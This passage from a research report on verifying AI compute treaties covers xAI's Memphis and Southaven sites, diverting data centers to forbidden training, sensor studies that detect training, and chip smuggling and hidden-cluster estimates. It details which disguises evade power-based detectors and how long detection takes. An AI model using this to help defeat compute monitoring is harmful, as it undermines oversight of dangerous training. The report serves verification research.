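For Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center, xAI again started with an existing building and added most of the power and cooling itself. It bought a one-million-square-foot property in southwest Memphis, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Expansion follows December announcement of supercomputer growth and tech partnership ecosystem*. By the dates given earlier, Colossus 2 took at most 15 months to reach a gigawatt, compared with 25 months for New Carlisle, the fastest campus built from the ground up. Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 MW of computing power and the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, more computing capacity than any other data center it tracks.

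Outsiders had more warning this time, partly because they were already watching xAI. In March 2025, the company sent the EPA documents that mentioned dozens more turbines at a site 11 miles from the first, as Wittenberg reported that May in *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis*. The computers were running by November, eight months after the filing.

The documents did not show where most of the turbines would go. According to the complaint in a later NAACP lawsuit, xAI installed at least 27 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025. Monitors who checked only Tennessee's air permits would have missed the plant. In Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, one neighbor said she knew nothing about it until black fences went up across the street.

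The turbines also helped outsiders estimate how much computing was under way. Epoch AI saw that they were connected and that little construction continued around them. From this and Musk's posts, it concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were in operation, according to 404 Media. This kind of inference is weaker when the owner doesn't discuss the site publicly.

Regulators disagreed about Southaven for more than a year:

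- In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that it needed no permit, because the turbines would sit on trailers and stay less than 12 months.
- On 15 January 2026, the EPA ruled that such turbines do need one. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight's thermal drone images showed 15 unpermitted turbines running. The state said the ruling changed nothing under its own rules.
- On 10 March, Mississippi granted a permit for 41 turbines, according to the NAACP (2026).
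- The EPA had still taken no action by April, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.
- On 30 October, a federal judge ruled that the plant is not exempt as a mobile source and let the NAACP's lawsuit go ahead, as Stan reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

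The possible fines are too small to discourage a builder in a hurry. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, a full year of fines would cost xAI about $1.2 billion. Waiting a year for 495 MW would have cost about twice as much, according to the Carnegie Endowment's illustrative estimate of the cost of delay.

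### Converting a cryptocurrency mine

A cryptocurrency mine can be a better starting point than a factory, because it already has a large power connection. But AI chips also need liquid cooling, backup power and fast networks, which the owner would usually have to add.

Outsiders could see new chillers and generators at a converted cryptocurrency mine, but several other warnings would be missing. The owner may not need to build a substation, install gas turbines or ask the utility for more power. The utility's meter would show a large load both before and after the conversion, though the load might be steadier afterwards. Monitors would do better to keep a list of mines and photograph each one regularly than to wait for an application.

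### How much capacity could a violator convert?

US cryptocurrency mines alone have enough power for several million AI chips. The 101 mines the Energy Information Administration measured could draw about 10 GW, roughly half the 19.6 GW capacity of the 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's current count. An average mine, at 102 MW, could supply 50,000 to 59,000 H100s. That number is roughly the cap Aguirre proposed and ten times the cap Miotti and colleagues proposed.

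The mining figures date from early 2024, and some of these mines may have closed or changed use since then. But the figures also leave out mines outside the United States.

Empty factories and warehouses are harder to count. As the Electrolux building shows, a site doesn't need a large power connection if it has gas nearby and room for turbines. xAI had contracts for gas and pipeline use, and it had held talks about seven or eight other sites before it chose Memphis. It evidently had more than one candidate, though some of the others may have been worse.

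Conversions on the scale of Colossus still seem to be rare. Of the five largest AI data centers by computing power, Colossus 2 is the only one known to have started with an existing building, while New Carlisle, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta were mostly built new. Companies that want a gigawatt of capacity usually prefer a purpose-built design with room to add more buildings.

Smaller conversions could be much more common than the known cases suggest. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A data center in an old warehouse is more likely than a new campus to be among them.

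Chips may limit a fast conversion more than buildings do. Forbes reported that Musk had redirected shipments of AI chips to xAI from the carmaker Tesla, another of his companies. A violator who had to order 100,000 chips after finding a building could lose much of the time saved by converting it.

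## How much warning is there when a running AI data center is diverted?

Outside observers may get no warning. The owner of a data center with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and one of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, without changing anything that a satellite can photograph. Researchers with sensors close to the chips have recognized training within seconds, but so far only on machines with up to eight chips. Monitors could use such sensors only where the owner or the agreement allows them access.

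Diversion is fast because the land, power connection, cooling and chips are already in place. The violator has to prepare software and training data, which can be done in an office or on a few chips, and then run the forbidden work. Breakout time shrinks from months or years to little more than the time the work takes to run.

### Three forms of diversion

The simplest way to divert a data center is to change the work its chips do. AI data centers mostly train models or run finished models to answer users' requests, which is called inference. An owner can switch from inference to training, or from a permitted training run to a forbidden one, by loading different software. No trucks arrive and no equipment appears outdoors. At most, the site's power draw becomes a little higher or steadier.

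An owner can also add chips within the existing power capacity. At Huawei's Horinger campus, filling the empty racks would add almost a third to the computing capacity. Newer chips can add more. At the efficiencies Epoch AI gives for Google's Omaha site, replacing 2026 chips with 2028 chips would multiply computing capacity by 2.7 on the same power. The owner couldn't swap racks one for one, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), roughly twice as much as the current standard rack. The same power and cooling would therefore support only about half as many racks.

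Outsiders could see deliveries and, with access to the utility's records, power use rising toward the site's limit. But an estimate based on the cooling equipment would stay the same, because that equipment was large enough from the start. Crews at Abilene needed about three months to install 50,000 chips, so monitors who track chip sales could still get a warning.

Moving chips to another site leaves more evidence when many are moved. Removing 100,000 H100s would cut the load by up to 128 megawatts, which would show up in the utility's records within a day and in thermal images soon afterwards. The new site also needs power and cooling, so its owner has to build or convert a facility. Removing a small number is much harder to notice. A thousand H100s make up 1% of the example site and fit in 125 servers, and the normal variation in the load would hide their removal. They could complete a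 run of 10^24 FLOP elsewhere in about a month.

| Form of diversion | What outsiders might notice | What has to happen before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the work | slightly higher or steadier power draw | software and data preparation |
| Adding chips | deliveries, power draw rising toward the site's limit | purchase and installation, probably weeks to months |
| Moving chips | trucks, less power and heat at the old site, work at the new one | transport, installation, and building or converting the new site |

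### How long a forbidden run takes

The running time depends on four numbers:

running time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If 100,000 of them average 40% of that speed, they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller site and for Colossus 2, which has 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

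| Site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| Colossus 2 | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |

At 8-bit precision, which the run times given earlier for Abilene and Memphis assume, each of these would be half as long.

The shortest times are theoretical, because starting a job on a million chips takes a while and training has to proceed in many sequential steps. Spreading each step over more chips usually means using more examples per step, and beyond a certain number the extra examples improve the model less. A violator with Colossus 2 would probably use a fraction of it for a run of 10^24 FLOP and finish in hours rather than minutes, though still within a working day.

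The agreement's computing limit also affects the breakout time. A violator who plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips exceeds a limit of 10^25 FLOP on the third day. If monitors stop the run after two weeks, the violator may still have a partly trained model that has used almost five times the permitted computing.

### What outsiders could learn in that time

If a satellite passes over a site every three days, a seven-hour run has a one in ten chance of being under way during a pass. The next table shows, for a site with 100,000 H100s, how much of each run would remain on average when new information arrives.

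| Source of information | Average wait | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image every 3 days | 1.5 days | run over | 1.4 days left | 27 days left |
| Monthly electricity record | 15 days | run over | run over | 14 days left |
| Hourly meter data, shared at once | half an hour | 6 hours left | 2.9 days left | 29 days left |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the first observation reveals the diversion and that the utility issues its monthly record on the last day of the month. But an ordinary satellite image would show the same roofs and cooling towers before, during and after the run.

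A monthly electricity total gives only a little information about whether a data center has been diverted. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes measurements from cloud data centers in which training came within about 3% of the hardware's maximum power and inference within about 21%. By those figures, switching a whole site from inference to training would raise its peak power by almost a quarter. If average power rose by the same proportion, a seven-hour run would add about 0.2% to the month's consumption, a run of 2.9 days about 2%, and a run of 29 days almost a quarter.

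Only the last of these would be likely to attract attention. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a monthly change of a few percent means little. Even a 25% rise could have an innocent explanation, such as more customers.

Hourly data would be more useful because they show how the load varies over the day. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as similar to a large, steady industrial load at this resolution, while inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. If a site that had always used less power at night began to draw the same amount around the clock, a utility could notice the change. It would need at least a few days to rule out chance or a holiday, which is fast enough to catch a month-long training run but not a three-day one. The method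 would also fail if the site had already been training permitted models.

Thermal images are little help either, because a diverted data center was already running and giving off heat. They might show that it has become somewhat hotter, but large volumes of cooling water warm and cool slowly, which probably blurs any rapid changes that could identify the work.

### What sensors inside the facility can recognize

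Training repeats a cycle in which the chips calculate at high power, exchange their results at lower power, and then update the model. Inference has no update, and its requests arrive irregularly. Four studies from 2026 use these differences to tell training from inference, with sensors at three distances from the chip.

The closest sensors are those already built into the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised runs when the program had seen no examples of that disguise. A state that controls the machines could also falsify the readings, so the method needs hardware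 that prevents the owner from tampering with them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, using AI models that were not in their program's training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a program trained on examples of the others. This caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power when the model updates raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%.

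Both studies taught a program to recognize training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the permitted work and looked for anything that differed from it. This suits an agreement better because monitors don't have to predict every way training might be disguised. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

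Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A monitoring system would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips that change their behavior together, as they would in a large run. The method also depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. If some permitted work is missing from the recording, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. If the recording includes forbidden training, the monitor may later miss such training without any sign of a problem.

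A single meter for the whole site would be much easier to install. When thousands of chips train together, they all pause at the same moment, about once a second, to exchange results, and their power falls by roughly 30%. For 100,000 H100s, that could be a swing of nearly 40 megawatts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a site and looked for this rhythm with a sonar technique that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. The technique detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run.

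Disguising training made it harder to detect. The most effective disguise the researchers tried hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but they still caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, a 29-day run would take 56 days, which would give monitors more time to detect it.

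The simulation also shows why ordinary electricity records reveal so little. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, the detection rate fell to 32%. An hourly record averages over a period 7,200 times as long as the method allows, so the rhythm disappears.

| Study | Position of the sensor | Evidence | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
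|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | in the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | on one chip's power cables | 1,610 recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy on new models | at least 98% with the extra test |
| Kimpson | on one chip's power cables | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | flagged as a departure from permitted work | at least 99.9% of five-second windows |
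| Kimpson and colleagues | on the site's power supply | simulation | at least 96% within five minutes | 87% within a day for the best disguise |

The site-wide result matters most for an agreement but has the weakest evidence. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility and invented their own model of how inference uses power. Other regular work, including large batches of inference, can produce a similar rhythm. Batteries that protect the grid from sudden swings could remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter, although a second meter between the batteries and the chips would still detect it. A test at one working data center would provide better evidence than another simulation.

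All of these methods need access. A meter on the supply cable, at the edge of the site or in the utility's substation, would be less intrusive than probes on every chip, but somebody would still have to install it and protect it from tampering. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, though easier if monitors could examine the code for a time. The newer experiments give some reason for optimism about the measurements themselves, but none of them tested a government with months to prepare.

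### Network traffic

Chips in a training run exchange large amounts of data at every step, while much inference traffic consists of short requests and answers. A monitor who could read the internal network would have strong evidence of whether the chips were training or running inference. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept traffic between chips and compare it with the work the owner has declared. They expect the devices could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would require new hardware designs.

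The position of the device also matters. Data centers connect their chips through several levels of switches, and chips in the same part of a cluster can exchange data without using the upper levels. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a device at an upper level can miss this traffic entirely. An observer outside the building would see even less, because a run on a single campus sends hardly any of its traffic over the internet. A sudden fall in user requests might suggest that a site had stopped serving users, but the requests might also have moved to another data center.

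Traffic between campuses would reveal more if the violator spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that groups of about 5,000 chips could eventually carry out a large run together. None of the sites would then need an unusual amount of power, and monitors would have to consider them jointly.

### Telling forbidden training from permitted training

Detecting training is enough to show a violation only if a site is permitted to run inference alone. Most draft agreements allow smaller training runs and limit total FLOP, which can't be determined from a rhythm in the power supply. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also detect permitted runs and could not reliably measure their size.

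Measuring the amount of computing is a separate problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computing a data center could have done, given its record of power use. Such limits tend to be loose, because the same energy can power very different amounts of computing, depending on the chips and the software.

Monitors could instead ask the owner to account for every hour of every chip, and check that the hours unaccounted for are too few for a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million H100-hours in a 30-day month, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within 1% to rule out such a run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 96% of the month's hours, so even rough accounts could rule it out. At Colossus 2, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than 0.1% of the available hours.

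Forbidden work may be inference rather than training. Scher and Thiergart note that future agreements may have to cover inference, and a company can use inference to automate AI research. Kimpson's approach has an advantage here because in principle it flags any departure from the declared work. But if the forbidden research used the same model in the same way as permitted customers do, the power record might look identical.

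### The "dry tinder" objection

Some proposed agreements would let computing capacity keep growing but restrict its use. The best known is AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until 2040. Companies publish their AI research and follow common safety rules, but they continue to build data centers. The data centers the plan relies on could therefore also be diverted.

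Tom Davidson calls this capacity "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next. By his reading of the plan, the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes the explosion five times faster, one that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

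Davidson adds that unused software advances would also accumulate. Researchers would publish new techniques even when the parties had banned their use, so a violator could adopt all of them at once. Gan's model of a pause relies on the same mechanism but has far milder numbers.

The exact speeds are very uncertain. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, puts the effect of a tenfold change in computing at a factor of six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Applied to Davidson's growth figures, that range gives six days to a month in 2033, and two hours to two and a half days in 2040. That range is for a single tenfold change, and there is little reason to trust it over four in a row.

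Extra computing also can't speed up research that has to wait for results, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't deliver its outcome on the first day. This is a good reason to doubt the 14-hour figure. It is less reassuring if the process takes several weeks, because most governments would need longer than that to agree on a response.

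*Plan A* proposes responding to a violation with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other side. Davidson doubts this would work because detection might take days, destruction might take days more, and a government might decide not to destroy the sites, since it would lose its own data centers in return.

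*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a reply by one of the scenario's co-authors, concedes much of the objection, accepting that extra computing could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no agreement. But it argues that computing capacity is easier to guard than software, which would leak to secret projects, and that more computing would let companies choose safer but less efficient methods. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own exposed data centers so that the other could not seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips in "cold storage", in proportions similar to those before the deal.

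The reply is more convincing about responding to a diversion than about detecting one. Placing a data center near a rival can shorten the time needed to disable the data center, but it doesn't help anyone notice what the chips are doing. The author also acknowledges that verification has to become more precise as capacity grows. If monitors can't account for 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to the work of 1,000 chips. After a hundredfold expansion, the same 1% would be equivalent to the work of 100,000 chips.

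Detection may not be the main difficulty, however. The reply puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%, and the chance that a secret project overtakes it, or is on track to, at about 20%. If a government left the deal openly, the detection delay would be zero and the window would equal the entire breakout time, but with enough tinder even that might be only weeks or days.

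Davidson is broadly sympathetic to the plan but would start with the opposite approach, which is to stop adding hardware and let software improve slowly. An agreement could permit more hardware later, but persuading owners to destroy valuable data centers would be very difficult. Larsen also suggests studying a version that limits computing instead of software, and thinks it might be easier to enforce. On detection time alone, they seem to be right, because a run takes longer with less capacity.

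### What a known location is worth

Monitors already know where a diverted data center is, so they don't have to search a country for it or rule out thousands of warehouses. They can photograph it as often as they like, and they can measure its normal power use and install sensors before anyone breaks a rule. If the site-wide meter works as well in practice as in simulation, it could detect an undisguised run within minutes, faster than any method of searching for hidden sites.

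Responders also know where the data center is and can find out beforehand which substations and power plants supply it, who operates it, and who has the authority to shut it down. A training run needs power until its last day, so an interruption at any point prevents at least the rest of the work. But the owner may already have copied the partly trained model elsewhere, a risk Davidson also raises, so an early interruption is worth much more than a late one.

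Knowing where a data center is doesn't guarantee a quick response. The dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis lasted for months although everyone knew where they were. To respond to a diversion in time, the parties would have to agree in advance on what evidence is sufficient and who may act on it, because they could not negotiate either within a few days.

The advantage also depends on the chips staying where they are. If the owner moves them, monitors know only where they used to be.

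## How large a hidden site could go unnoticed?

Nobody working from public information can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A government that starts collecting chips before an agreement takes effect might keep far more outside the agreement, possibly a few million. Researchers estimate these numbers mostly by counting chips, because monitors who miss a building may still notice that its chips are unaccounted for.

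### Counting chips

Chip accounting works by subtraction:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips traced to owners

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that manufacturers have made 20.2 million AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitors could trace much of this remainder too, but that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

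Many of the 3.36 million chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 MW of data center capacity, enough to power more than 400,000 H100s by the figures given earlier.

The bigger problem is precision. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had not been subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This had inflated the category by around a million H100-equivalents, and the world total by 5%. That error was as large as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten think could be hidden. A treaty body with access to the manufacturers' sales records would make fewer such errors, but a site with 100,000 chips is only 0.5% of 20.2 million. Monitors could notice it by subtraction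 only if they knew both totals to within a fraction of a percent.

### Why ownership is not location

The figure of one million is an upper bound only if every traced chip is where its owner says it is. Epoch AI's ownership count doesn't cover location. It usually records chips when the manufacturer delivers them, sometimes to a company that assembles servers. The chips may start working weeks or months later, in another country.

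Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, illustrates the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses "diversion" to mean redirecting chips to smugglers, cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so have the computing power of roughly 111,000 H100s, enough to fill a site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. All of them had a known owner on paper. The smuggling allegation is unproven, and Epoch AI allows that none of these chips may have been smuggled.

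Epoch AI's database of data centers is closer to what monitors need because it records where the computing is located. Its coverage has grown quickly.

| Date | Sites covered | Share of the world's AI computing located |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the US | about 15% (2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents) |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 96–99, depending on the page | 46% (90% range 30–79%) |

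Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% figure to their newer total of 20.2 million chips, which would mean about 3 million located chips instead of the 2.5 million Epoch AI reported.

Epoch AI's best estimate is that it has not located 54% of the world's AI computing, though the true figure could be anywhere from 21% to 70%. It concentrates on large data centers that opened in 2024 or later. The share it has located roughly tripled in a little over a year as it studied more sites, so it probably just hasn't looked for most of the rest yet. Still, the uncertainty in the estimate is many times larger than the computing at a hidden site with 100,000 chips, so the estimate could not reveal such a site.

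Customs records can at least narrow the search to a country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. But smuggled chips don't appear correctly in these records.

### What smuggling shows about missing chips

Chip smuggling into China is the best real-world evidence of how many chips can go unaccounted for. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, giving buyers there a strong incentive to get around the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time.

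The estimate combines two approaches. In the first, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of redirecting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the second approach, Epoch AI estimated the number of sellers in China's gray market and how much each one sold, which gives about 700,000.

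Both figures depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have noticed about a quarter of the smuggled computing, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Its report gives the range for this rate as 10% to 80% in one part and 10% to 60% in another. According to a ChinaTechNews commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Chinese companies and the military hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be about 560,000 H100-equivalents, though the commentary may not be based on independent evidence.

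If an agreement began tomorrow, American monitors couldn't identify the owners of smuggled chips in China equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s, and would depend on Beijing to declare them. These chips aren't necessarily in secret sites. Selling them is legal inside China, and most probably run ordinary commercial work.

The most computing China's government could hold back from existing supplies is the country's whole stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of that stock. Adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computing gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Working backward from the computing that China's AI companies seem to need gives 2.8 million. The close agreement is partly luck, since the second method involves a lot of guesswork. A realistic hidden project would be much smaller than either figure, because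 part of the stock is in large known data centers such as Horinger, which could not be emptied without anyone noticing.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

*Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, gives the most specific forecast of a hidden project. It estimates that if China began setting chips aside one year before a deal with the United States, China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range, so the supplement puts the chance that the true share falls outside it at one in five.

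These estimates assume that China runs the effort well and that the United States carries out the plan's policies well. Those policies include joint control over new chips, tracing old ones through sales records, and moving nearly all of them into data centers that the other side can inspect. A less capable American government would presumably miss more.

The scenario projects a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, the year of the deal, which is ten times the total Koopmanschap and Barten used. The percentages then correspond to a range of 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese project has about 500,000.

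The next table compares the estimates, using the same assumptions about running time as the previous section. The 2029 rows also use the power efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Power for the whole project | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, low end | 10,000 | 0.05% | 17–20 MW | 9.5 months |
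| Koopmanschap and Barten, high end | 100,000 | 0.5% | 174–203 MW | 29 days |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 200,000 | 0.1% | 105–120 MW | 14 days |
| AI Futures Project, scenario branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 260–310 MW | 6 days |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 790–920 MW | 2 days |
| AI Futures Project, high end | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1.5–1.7 GW | 1 day |

Even the smallest project in the table could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, in about three days. The high-end project could reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest limit in the four drafts, in about ten days.

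Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, simplifies the estimate by describing 98.5% of existing chips as traceable and 1.5% as possibly hidden. The 1.5% figure is close to the pessimistic end of the range and about twice the median.

Obtaining chips unnoticed is also easier than running them unnoticed, and the median of 1.5 million does not account for later detection. A project of that size would need almost as much power as New Carlisle or Abilene, and even the low end would need more than ten times the 10 MW above which satellites have reliably recognized data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise consider 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide, though they cannot rule it out.

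Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have hardly studied sites whose owners actively try to hide them, so their range is very uncertain. They also leave out consumer graphics chips and don't examine how the United States and China would check work inside each other's borders. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing the scenario, and remain quite uncertain. Neither estimate has been tested against a real case, so the ranges are better read as informed judgments than as measurements.

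### What preparing beforehand does to the window

A government that prepares before an agreement uses up part of the breakout time while no rule forbids it. If P is the time spent preparing, the window after the agreement takes effect is:

W = (B − P) − D

Suppose a violator wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which takes about a month once the chips are installed. Suppose also that monitors recognize the site two months after work begins or the agreement takes effect, whichever is later. A year of preparation then shortens the window as follows.

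| Route | Breakout time | Window without preparation | Time left after a year of preparation | Window after a year of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New construction at Abilene's pace | 17 months | 15 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Conversion at the pace of Colossus 1 | 7 months | 5 months | 1 month | −1 month |

The converted building would have been ready for months when the agreement took effect, so only the run itself would remain. The same is true of a diverted data center, but inspectors would already know where that one was.

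Detection could also take longer than two months at the start of an agreement. Monitors would have to check a country's entire stock of chips at once, and the equipment to do this may not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for monitoring data centers in *Plan A* to take one to two years to get ready. If the parties wait until after signing to build it, a prepared violator could finish a large training run long before the first proper inspection.

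Old records can recover some of the lost warning. Satellite operators keep their images, so an analyst who becomes suspicious of a building can look up when crews cleared the land and installed the cooling. The Federation of American Scientists checked Khazna's announcements in Ajman this way. Sales and customs records also go back several years, and they help most if monitors begin reading them before the agreement starts.

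Preparation affects how many chips a hidden project has even more than it affects how long detection takes. Once monitors track every new chip from the factory, the project can add few more, so it is mostly limited to the chips it collected beforehand. The first inventory is therefore unusually important, because if it misses 500,000 H100-equivalents, even perfect tracking afterwards won't reveal them.

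Negotiations take months or years, and everyone knows roughly what the rules will be, so the parties can't easily avoid giving each other time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's choice of one year of preparation is therefore not especially pessimistic. A government that expected an agreement two or three years in advance could collect more chips, but it would have to keep them secret for longer.

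### Would spies or whistleblowers reveal it?

People can reveal a hidden site, as can the physical traces left by buildings and missing chips. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would protect whistleblowers, and four include interviews or intelligence from human sources. Two would monitor where AI researchers work, since a secret project needs skilled staff. By contrast, the drafts by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain no specific policy for finding hidden sites.

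One critic of *Plan A*, who would rather dismantle the chip supply chain than let it grow, puts the chance that espionage would expose a hidden project above 70%. *Plan A* also says that somebody would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually. Its confidence is much higher for 2040 than for the early years, because it expects that by then there will be working lie detectors and AI systems that can inspect secret data without disclosing it. Neither exists today in a form that governments could rely on.

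The critic gives no time limit for the 70% risk of eventual exposure, so exposure may come too late. If the risk were the same every year and the cumulative risk reached 70% after a decade, the yearly risk would be about 11%.

A simple calculation shows how much time matters. Let N be the number of people who know what a site is for, and q the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year. Over T years:

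chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × T)

The table assumes that q is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| People who know | Within 1 month | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 4% | 39% | 99% |

With these numbers, a project that employs 500 people for a decade almost certainly leaks, while a month-long training run almost certainly doesn't. Small projects are less likely to be exposed than large ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten also expect, because they employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. The formula overstates the chance of a leak by treating each person's decision as independent, since people who face the same threats and share the same loyalties may all stay silent.

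The record on AI chips is mixed. China's main spy agency ran a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips, and details became public only in November 2026, years after it began, as Ilie reported in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (2026). That delay doesn't show when American intelligence learned of the campaign. In the Supermicro case, a US agency had stopped shipments to the suspected buyer long before prosecutors made their allegations public. Governments may therefore have much more warning than press reports suggest. The closest historical test is the search for hidden nuclear plants.

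A tip also has to be specific enough to act on. The AI Futures Project's estimate uses a demanding standard, "unambiguous evidence". If a spy reports that a secret data center exists somewhere in a province, monitors have a reason to search, but other governments may not accept the report as grounds for ending an agreement or attacking a building.

### Would so small a share matter?

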